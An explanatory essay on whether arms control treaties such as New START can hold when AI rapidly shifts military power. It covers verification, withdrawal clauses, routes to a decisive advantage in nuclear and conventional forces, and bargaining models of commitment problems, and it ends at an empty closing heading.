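# Whether arms control treaties hold when AI shifts military power rapidly

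## What is an arms control treaty, and when does it hold?

An arms control treaty is a legally binding agreement between states that limits the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Governments have made such treaties on battleships, poison gas, landmines and nuclear missiles, some between two countries and others among more than 150.

New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* that limited long-range nuclear weapons, is a useful example. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it expired in February 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however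 many it could carry. Deployed launchers for intercontinental missiles had to be at bases for such missiles, and neither country could permanently base the weapons covered by the treaty abroad. Within these limits, each country could choose its own mix of weapons and replace old missiles with better ones.

Other treaties eliminate a type of weapon or restrict testing, use or acquisition. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, without specifying a power level or wavelength. The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), mainly aims to keep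 states that lack nuclear weapons from acquiring them.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement, and most of these limits would mean little without it. Under New START, each country monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to hide weapons from the other's sensors. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty added 18 short-notice inspections a year, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency on all their peaceful nuclear material.

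Verification gives other states time to respond to a violation. It guards against breakout, which means leaving or violating a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Suppose a violation takes twelve months to yield a usable advantage, inspectors detect it after four, and the other side needs six more to respond. The other side then has two months to spare. If the violation yields an advantage in six months instead, the response comes four months too late, even though inspectors detect the violation just as quickly.

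### Declarations and confidence-building measures

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A "protocol" or "convention" can therefore be a treaty. A political declaration, by contrast, is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal obligation.

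The United States drew up a declaration of this kind on military AI, and 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) go through it paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene helped to develop the declaration, and the two write openly as its promoters. Its ten measures are worded with "should", whereas New START's articles use "shall". The declaration gives other governments no right to inspect anything. One measure is that military AI should be auditable, but Steene and Jenks explain that this means auditable by a state's own defence personnel.

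Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of tests, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. In practice, they overlap with arms control. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* lists hotlines, exchanges of officers and warnings of missile tests, but also restrictions on the number of weapons in use, which closely resemble arms control. New START's factory notices served as a confidence-building measure even though a binding treaty required them.

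Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an agreement's legal form matters little. They point to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts missile exports, and to American and Soviet restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons, which no formal agreement required. They may be right, but they also find that arms control works mostly for weapons that militaries do not especially value. Restraint over such weapons may need no legal support because militaries give up so little. And the export regime limits only what its members sell, not what they keep in their own arsenals. These cases don't settle whether legal form helps with a weapon that both sides badly want.

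### Why states comply

No authority stands above states to enforce a treaty. The Vienna Convention requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith, but its remedies are weak. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, by repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose, the other may suspend or terminate it. If they disagree about whether a breach occurred, they seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, which produces only recommendations. The main legal penalty for cheating on an arms limit is therefore that the other party may stop observing it too, which it would probably do even without legal permission.

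Treaties therefore depend mainly on reciprocity. Each side complies because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if any country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre also cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow studied the laws of war during active conflicts, so his finding may not fully apply to peacetime limits on stockpiles. Peacetime violations are easier to hide and take longer to cause harm, so the other side may respond late or not at all.

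Reputation is a second support, since a government that breaks its word may find fewer partners next time, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), allows for many kinds of pressure in peacetime but attributes restraint in the heat of war to fear of reprisal, with international disapproval counting for little. Recent exits from the Mine Ban Treaty, a 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, also suggest that reputation is a weak restraint. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025. Estonia's foreign minister, quoted by RBC-Ukraine in *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), argued against unilateral restrictions "that the adversary does not observe", referring to Russia, which had never joined.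 The remaining parties recorded their "regret" that December, and several delegations thought even that wording too mild, as Abramson (2026) recounts in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The five had a sympathetic reason and withdrew lawfully, so a state caught cheating might suffer more damage to its reputation.

Treaties also hold because each side has an interest in staying. A treaty limits the rival's forces, provides information about them, and can save money. The signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty wanted above all to avoid an expensive race in warships. An American planner who could rely on New START's cap did not have to prepare for twice as many Russian warheads. But this interest depends on what each government thinks it could get without the treaty, and that estimate changes when the balance of power shifts.

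### How treaties end

Some treaties expire. New START had a term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Under the NPT, the parties were to decide after twenty-five years how long the treaty would last, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

States can also withdraw lawfully, usually on easy terms. Under Article XIV of New START, a party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". It had to describe the events in its notice, and the treaty ended three months after the other party received it. The withdrawing government alone decided whether the events were extraordinary. The NPT has nearly the same wording and also requires three months' notice, which must go to the UN Security Council as well as the other parties. The 2002 US-Russian treaty on strategic reductions, whose text Outlook India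 printed, required three months' notice but no reason. The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice, and a country at war cannot withdraw.

A state that suspends a treaty stops performing it but does not leave. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it, if all the parties consent, or in response to a material breach. During the suspension, the parties must not obstruct the treaty's resumption. Governments do not always meet these conditions before suspending a treaty. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, although the article on ending the treaty provided only for withdrawal. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, and the other parties replied that the treaty did not provide for suspension.

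The last way out is to break the limits in secret while remaining a party and attending the meetings. The state's formal record then looks the same as if it had complied. Germany and Japan secretly broke limits this way between the world wars, as Maurer (2018) notes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

### Three tests

People who disagree about whether a treaty "held" are often asking different questions. It helps to separate three of them.

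1. Is the treaty legally in force?
2. Are the parties complying with it?
3. Does it still achieve its purpose?

Lawyers can usually answer the first question from the documents. The second requires verifying compliance, and even perfect compliance can mislead, because governments can easily comply with a nominal agreement, one they sign or announce but that does not change what they would have done without it. This is presumably why CNAS counts arms control as successful only where it restrains what states do.

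Purpose is the most contested of the three, because the parties may never have shared one. Maurer distinguishes disarmament (fewer weapons, and weaker institutions for producing them), stability (limits on weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage (holding a rival back more than oneself). He argues that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a US-Soviet limit on missile defences, served all three purposes for different supporters. Anyone applying the third test therefore has to specify which purpose they mean.

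A treaty can fail only that test. Before the First World War, states had banned projectiles that released poison gas. At the Second Battle of Ypres, German troops released chlorine from canisters instead. Lamberth and Scharre judge that the ban's wording technically permitted this, but the ban did not protect the soldiers in the trenches.

An invented case shows how the third failure can cause the second. Two rivals, Arden and Boral, agree to keep no more than 500 nuclear missiles each. They want stability, meaning that neither should ever believe it could strike first and escape retaliation. Both think 50 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack. Boral keeps 200 missiles in fixed silos and 300 on trucks that move around. When the two sign the treaty, Arden could destroy all the silos but find only a tenth of the trucks, so 270 of Boral's missiles would survive a first strike.

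Some years later Arden builds an AI system that combines satellite images, radio signals and traffic data to find 95 per cent of the trucks. A first strike would now leave Boral with 15 missiles. Arden has not broken the treaty, which limits missiles but not software. Alarmed, Boral's generals hide 80 extra missiles in tunnels. Boral would then have 95 missiles left after a first strike, well above the 50, but Arden doesn't know about the 80. Its planners still expect only 15 to survive, so they think a first strike might work and could act on that belief in a crisis. Neither government has given notice of withdrawal, because each wants the other to stay bound. The treaty is still in force, but Boral is violating it and it no longer prevents what both sides signed it to prevent.

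### When the balance changes

Boral's problem was a power shift, a change in what each state could expect to win by force. Power shifts also matter for alliances, which are agreements in which states promise to help defend one another, because the value of such a promise depends on what the ally can do and what it would risk by helping.

Power shifts caused by AI are hard for treaty-makers to handle. AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and Lamberth and Scharre liken it to electricity more than to any single weapon. The easiest ingredient of AI to count is compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Arden's tracking system might have run on a frontier model, and an inspector counting missiles would have had no reason to ask about it.

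International law makes little room for changed circumstances. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty over a fundamental change only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A rival's leap in military AI could perhaps meet the second condition. The third looks harder to meet, because a duty to stay under 1,550 warheads remains the same even if keeping it becomes more dangerous. A government whose treaty has a "supreme interests" clause would have little need for Article 62, since it could withdraw under that clause instead.

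The drafters of New START knew that their bargain depended on the state of technology at the time. They recorded in the preamble that existing missile defences "do not undermine the viability and effectiveness" of either side's offensive forces. But they planned for change at the pace they were used to. The parties had seven years to come down to the limits, and an amendment needed the same ratification as the treaty itself. A party that saw a new kind of strategic weapon emerging could raise it in a joint commission, with no guarantee that anything would follow. Withdrawal took three months, which made it the quickest remedy for a government that feared a rapid shift in military power and could not count on its rival's consent to new terms.

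## Could AI give one state a decisive military advantage, and how fast?

A three-month exit clause lets a state leave a treaty in time only if military power takes longer than three months to shift. People disagree sharply about how fast and how far AI could shift it. The most extreme claim is that AI could let one state dominate all the others.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes a very similar definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* uses a narrower definition that is easier to test, under which a state has the advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

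*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in many contests but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that fear. A treaty can fail long before any state reaches either level, as the one between Arden and Boral did.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote him in *The Manhattan Trap* to criticise the race that his claim seems to justify. They point out that for the advantage to be decisive, the leap in military capability would have to be abrupt, because rivals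 could keep pace with a gradual one, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents.

### The nuclear obstacle

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon argues that this is why a bigger economy and a better army no longer bring victory over a nuclear-armed rival (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one.

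Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, applied this reasoning to AI in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay and again in a March 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy's example is North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic weight, yet they can do little to coerce it on the issues it cares about most.

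To escape this situation, an attacker would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, cut the rival's leaders off from them, shoot down the missiles in flight, or combine these methods. The attacker would have to be sure in advance that this would reduce the expected retaliation to a level it could accept.

A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, each carrying 200 warheads (Winter-Levy's upper figure), and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, at least 200 warheads survive, and a missile defence that stopped nine in ten would still let at least 20 through. The calculation assumes that the ten attempts succeed or fail independently. A hidden fault in the tracking software could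 make the attacker miss several submarines at once, and the attacker could not find the fault by rehearsing, because nobody can test a first strike on a real enemy.

Specialists disagree about how much retaliation is unacceptable, a political question on which Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long leaned towards the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that preparing to limit the damage is worthwhile. On the second view, AI could provide a useful advantage well before it made a perfect strike possible.

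A leader would also have to be willing to attack. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never used them to disarm its rival. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale expects such restraint to weaken, citing work by the political scientists Lieber and Press on missile accuracy. Very accurate missiles could destroy silos using small warheads that produce little fallout, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That estimate covers only a successful strike.

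### Cyber attack on command systems

American nuclear command runs on more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An attacker would have to break into enough of a rival's equivalent systems to stop a launch order, and disable them all at once without anyone noticing beforehand. It would then have to destroy the weapons, because Fearon points out that a cyber attack on communications would only delay a launch.

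Governments can defend their nuclear command systems by keeping them off outside networks and by building several independent ones. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. An attacker would have to test its malware on a model of the rival's network, built from whatever its spies had learned. Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response if its leadership was dead.

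Winter-Levy nevertheless considers cyber attack the most uncertain part of the question, and the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command. Pimpale, who is much more worried about deterrence overall, doubts that an attacker could take over early-warning systems outright. He expects more modest interference, such as using software vulnerabilities to confuse or delay a warning. Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover such vulnerabilities. A delay of minutes matters because a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

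Cyber attacks could change the military balance without affecting nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a weapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Fearon accepts that a state that could disable an enemy's communications while keeping its own secure might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a time, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides had such tools, neither could fully trust its own equipment, and he thinks this might make them slightly less willing to attack.

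### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are the hardest targets to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably locate these submarines, states would be less confident that they could retaliate.

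In Pimpale's account, such a search would combine satellites with underwater drones. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. In clear weather, laser sensors in orbit might find even a stationary submarine at depths down to about 200 metres. But satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so drones would have to follow it until the attack. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, and a network dense enough to sweep the oceans would take longer.

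The other side would meanwhile take countermeasures. It could jam the sensors or lower decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon repeats a colleague's suggestion that America and Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where enemy hunters could not follow. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

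Such forecasts depend on how fast the science moves. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the old rate. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. Stefanick's 20 years of progress would take two. This is a thought experiment, though, and someone would still have to build the sensors and deploy them at sea.

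Deterrents have had temporary gaps before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to find them all. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

Missiles on trucks look like an easier problem for AI. Militaries already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and photographs of Chinese launchers on parade could help train a system to recognise them. In most unclassified studies, the attacker fires nuclear warheads at the whole area where a truck might be, so it doesn't need an exact position. A system that shrinks this area would also reduce the number of warheads the attacker needs, which could matter a great deal because warheads are limited.

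But many of the countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive faster. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research institute, argues that no computer may be able to combine all the necessary sensor data when faced with such deception. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would make so strong a claim. If Geist is wrong, finding every truck is still difficult in practice, as even Arden's system missed some of Boral's.

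### Missile defence

Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to meet hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and must tell real warheads from decoys. AI could improve tracking and perhaps help engineers design lighter interceptors. But Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

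Pimpale argues that if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead might build interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile.

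The figures are illustrative, but they are not quite consistent. Cutting the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and defenders may need several interceptors for each missile and its decoys.

Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all this work for free, the remaining 31 to 51 per cent would still limit the fall in spending to a factor of two or three. To cut spending by a factor of ten, AI would also have to make parts and production much cheaper. As evidence that it could, Pimpale notes that a device satellites use to determine their orientation can cost over $100,000, although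 its physical components may cost only a few thousand. However, savings on one component do not establish that a whole defence system would become ten times cheaper.

A rival could also evade missile defences. Fearon mentions manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, undersea drones and small bombs smuggled into the country in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Given these alternatives, it is hard to see how even an excellent missile defence could make a state certain of stopping an attack.

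### Mass autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons could give a state a large conventional advantage if it could make them in huge numbers, control them together and replace losses quickly. In his opinion piece *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that this is already changing warfare. He reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and that Chinese manufacturers should produce between 8 and 15 million this year. In December 2025, the Pentagon published a plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. These totals are a poor measure of fighting power because they mix very different machines, but they do show where production is concentrated.

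Ferguson sets nuclear weapons aside when he lists what will determine military power, which is a large exception. Fearon accepts that better drones could help a state take or hold territory, as they helped Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh, and he worries about what AI-guided missiles could do to American forces early in a war over Taiwan. But he doubts that drones would allow anyone to conquer a nuclear power, and he guesses that they would favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground where improved sensors can find them.

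So drone swarms seem more likely to give a state dominance below the nuclear level than a strategic monopoly. That dominance could still upset an agreement on conventional forces, or an alliance whose members count on tanks and ships to hold a border.

### AI that speeds up weapons research

The last route, automating AI research, could make all the others possible. AI systems that did most AI research might help build better systems, which would do the research faster still, so a small lead could grow into a large one. The leading state would then use its AI in physics, materials and engineering, and field new weapons before anyone else caught up. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore see superintelligence as a way to accelerate all military innovation. They compare the only state to have it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

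Forecasts of when this might begin vary widely. Writing in 2025 for the RAND collection, Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. In the same volume, and writing the same year, Karl Mueller did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can outperform people at a broad range of complex tasks, before the 2030s. He assumed that economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to integrate it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, the first step of this route may be near, but the later steps could still be far off.

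The later steps require more than thinking, since even a brilliant drone design needs factories, test ranges, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Fearon also objects to arguments that assume superintelligence could do anything physics permits, because no policy could counter such a threat. He prefers to ask what it could not do. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to decide which way to attack, no AI could predict his choice before the order goes out.

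In 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, listed five security problems that AGI might cause, with "decisive wonder weapons" first and a systemic shift in the balance of power second. Fearon thinks both are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. According to Patell and Guest, Coates also thinks a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely, even if only one state had powerful AI, because so many technical conditions would have to hold at once.

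They make a strong case that no state could gain a complete and lasting monopoly, at least over a rival that maintains its nuclear forces, but a weaker case against a temporary advantage. Winter-Levy says that dangerous periods will arise if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. He adds that rivals could see a country building interceptors or filling the sea with sensors and respond while the work went on, but might never notice that it had begun to analyse its existing satellite images with better software.

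This suggests that the military advantages AI could deliver fastest are also the least complete. Better software could improve a cyber attack or the search for missile-carrying trucks within months, but software alone would not sink a submarine. The changes that might make a disarming strike possible need hardware that takes years to build. An arms control treaty could fail after the software improves, before that hardware exists.

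### A model's lead and a military lead

AI companies compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as programming or mathematics. Having the model that leads on these tests may not give a company's government a better army. The armed forces first have to buy the model, connect it to their own data and equipment, check that it works under attack, and train people to use it. They may also have to rewrite their plans.

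Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior American national security figures, who often named adoption of AI as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the military to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Ferguson credits the United States with the world's leading AI industry, yet the country planned to make only a small fraction as many drones as Ukraine makes, and the first drone designed to fly from its aircraft carriers was not cleared for low-rate production until May 2026.

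A state would also be fighting with models that private companies built. The Pentagon has some access through contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but much of the most capable AI remains a commercial product. Rivals can also benefit from a leader's work. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their results and put them to military use more effectively. Ferguson notes that the website Hugging Face hosts thousands of freely available models, which makes it easier for smaller powers to follow.

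All of this makes it slower to turn an AI lead into military power, but AI companies can still overtake one another much faster than diplomats can write a treaty.

| Clock | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Negotiating SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreements on strategic arms, 1969–1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| Treaty | Bringing SALT I into force after signature | 4 months |
| Treaty | Negotiating New START, 2009–2010 | About 1 year |
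| Treaty | Bringing New START into force after signature | 10 months |
| Treaty | Notice required to leave | 6 months for SALT I; 3 months for New START |
| AI | A material change in the balance between competitors, according to Brundage | Weeks or months |
| AI | A new version of a Ukrainian drone or its software, according to Ferguson | Weeks |

A change in the balance between AI companies is not the same as a change in what two states could win by force, and updating a drone does not create a new kind of army. Brundage was also giving a general judgement about competition, not measuring how long each leader stayed ahead. Even so, treaty-makers have reason to worry about the pace of AI development. New START was negotiated quickly by two governments that had been making such treaties for decades, and it still took almost two years from the opening of talks to entry into force. In that time,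 the AI systems the negotiators had in mind at the start could have become obsolete several times over.

Governments have more time to negotiate over hardware than over software. A government that fears space-based interceptors, for instance, could begin talks when its rival announces the programme and still have years before the system is complete. If it fears a piece of software, it may have to begin talks before it has any evidence that the software exists.

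### When belief is enough

Governments rarely know exactly what a rival's AI can do, so they act on what they believe. Mueller argues that what leaders expect matters more for deterrence than the actual speed of progress. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might consider preventive action, such as sabotaging a data centre, even if that belief was wrong.

Beliefs about AI are also harder to correct than beliefs about nuclear tests, because a software breakthrough leaves no particles in the air to collect. When the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb until they saw further evidence.

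Outsiders can also misread a company's ties to its government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. Public boasts about racing to superintelligence encourage that reading. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

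Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the RAND collection, thinks this period of ambiguity could be more dangerous than AGI itself, so she suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because everyone would learn sooner how they compared with their rivals. Brundage disagrees, because haste leads companies and governments to neglect safety precautions. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, but a state that believes it is ahead has reasons to conceal how it got there. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise treats beliefs about technological progress as a separate influence on the risks countries will take with AI in nuclear forces.

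Fear of a future capability has shaped arsenals before. American missile defences can't stop a full Russian attack. But concern about how they might develop, together with America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to avoid them. If AI made states doubt their deterrents, Pimpale expects they would enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. They might also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, in case an enemy cut off their leaders. Each step would make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental war more likely.

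Boral could have broken its treaty because of a mistake like this. Suppose Arden's system finds only 40 per cent of the trucks, but its makers claim it finds 95 per cent and Boral's generals believe them. A first strike would actually leave Boral with 180 missiles, more than three times what it needs to deter an attack. But the generals cannot test Arden's software, so they hide the 80 extra missiles in the tunnels.

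## Why can a fast shift in power break an agreement both sides want?

Boral broke its treaty because its generals misjudged Arden's software, and better information would have prevented the breach. But two governments can be unable to reach a deal even when both know exactly how strong each side is and agree that a deal would serve them better than a fight.

James Fearon explained why in a 1995 article on the causes of war. Robert Powell, a fellow political scientist, developed the explanation in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Both asked why rational governments ever fight. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so however a war ends, both could have done better by agreeing on the same division beforehand and sharing what the war would have destroyed.

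One explanation is that states lack information about each other. A state may bluff about its strength, and a rival that wants to concede as little as possible may offer too little. But Powell thinks this gives an odd account of how the Second World War began in Europe. Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions that it hoped would satisfy him. War became more likely as Britain learned more about him. A few days before it began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. This is a problem for Sarah Kreps's hope that a more open AI race would be safer, because what governments learned about each other could be both true and alarming.

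### A promise that nothing enforces

The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot convince others that it will keep a promise once it has grown stronger. Suppose a strong state is declining while its weaker rival is rising. The declining state could fight now, probably win, and secure most of what they dispute for years to come. The rising state would rather make concessions than fight. But it can concede only so much at once, so an offer good enough to prevent war has to include a share of the benefits in later years.

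The rising state will be stronger by the time it has to keep its promise. It could then demand better terms and threaten to fight for them, and no court would stop it. The declining state can see this coming, so it relies on the promise only as far as the rising state will still have reason to honour it. If it expects to get less that way than by fighting now, it fights while it has the advantage. Both states end up with less than the promise would have given them if kept. The rising state would gladly give up its freedom to change the terms later, but it has no way to do so.

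Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties could save their legal fees by going to an arbitrator. Arbitration works only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling or go to court anyway.

Some prizes look impossible to share, such as the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Fearon thought such a prize could in principle be enough to explain a war. Powell disagrees, because two states could draw lots for it. If each state's chance of winning the draw matched its chance of winning a war, both would do better, since neither would lose lives and money in fighting. But the loser might not accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

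### How large a shift is too large?

Powell showed that this problem makes a peaceful bargain impossible when the expected shift in power in one period exceeds the bargaining surplus. The shift is how much more the rising state could secure by force if it waited one period. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two states could expect to get by fighting now, so it is roughly what they save by staying at peace.

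Suppose two states dispute a strait whose tolls are worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and both value next year's tolls as much as this year's. A war would cost each side 0.1, and the winner would keep the tolls for both years. The declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war this year, so fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 to it.

If there is peace, the declining state can get at most all of this year's tolls, which are worth 1. By next year, its chance of winning a war will have fallen to *p*. The rising state could then expect 1 − *p* − 0.1 from fighting, and it won't settle for less. That leaves at most *p* + 0.1 for the declining state, so peace is worth at most 1 + *p* + 0.1 to it over the two years.

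| | If *p* falls to 0.5 | If *p* falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's gain from fighting this year | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Most that peace can offer it | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Rising state's gain from fighting this year | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rising state's gain from fighting next year | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shift in power | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bargaining surplus | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Can the deal hold? | Yes | No |

The deal fails once *p* drops below 0.4. Even at 0.3, both states would prefer some divisions to war. For example, the declining state could take all of this year's tolls and 0.6 of next year's, for a total of 1.6, and leave the rising state 0.4. Each would get 0.1 more than by fighting. But the declining state knows today that the rising state would no longer accept 0.4 next year, when it could get 0.6 by fighting.

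Caring about the future makes the problem worse, even though reciprocity depends on each side valuing what it will gain from later cooperation. Powell shows that the effect depends on whether power is shifting. If rivals play the same game repeatedly, the balance of power stays the same, his condition for failure never holds, and the threat of future retaliation can support cooperation. If one rival is gaining strength, the other fears being worse off later, so the more it cares about the future, the more it has to gain by acting now.

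An advantage from attacking first has the same effect. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to attack first, which immediately shifts power to the rival. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the value of the disputed territory. By Powell's formula, patient states will fight if attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A cyber weapon that worked only against an unprepared enemy could have this effect, even if neither country was growing faster than the other.

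### Leaving a treaty instead of fighting

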